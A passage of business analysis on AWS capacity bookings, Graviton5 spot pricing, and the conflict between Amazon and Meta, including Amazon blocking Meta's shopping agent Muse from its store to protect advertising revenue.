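Smaller customers could have trouble getting processors if a few companies reserve most of them. Jassy said that AWS capacity was booked for the rest of 2026 and most of 2027 (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon earnings preview*). Amazon has tried to protect some access. It refused the two requests for all of its Graviton capacity, and Jassy said in October that it was holding back "a fair bit of capacity" while planning its largest deals.

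Prices for Graviton5 servers don't suggest that small customers had been shut out by October. AWS would not have offered such large spot discounts in Ohio and northern Virginia that month if it had no idle machines there. Spare capacity was much more expensive in Singapore, so access may depend on location. The claim that AWS is fully booked is probably more accurate for accelerators and data centre power than for Graviton5.

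### A customer that competes

Meta can build its own data centres and may leave when the contract ends. Jassy says AWS's strength comes from customers that keep their data and applications there, run AI nearby and then buy more storage, computing and networking. He contrasts this with companies that mainly host GPUs or rent out data centre capacity for short periods. Meta's contract is much longer than those rentals but is otherwise closer to them than to the business Jassy describes. Meta keeps most of its data in its own buildings, and if it runs its own software on plain servers, it has little reason to buy other AWS services.

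The two companies are already in conflict over Meta's agent. In April, Jassy told analysts that Amazon was talking to the developers of outside shopping agents about improving the customer experience. In September, Amazon blocked Muse from its online store, according to Herrera, because an agent that shops for its user bypasses the ads on Amazon's pages.

Advertising brought Amazon $19.6 billion in the third quarter, while the Graviton contract would bring in $0.4 billion to $1.3 billion a quarter on the estimates above. A 2% to 6% fall in advertising revenue would therefore cancel out the revenue from Meta. Amazon can rent servers to Meta and still keep Muse out of its store, but that policy could cost it more sales as more people shop through agents.
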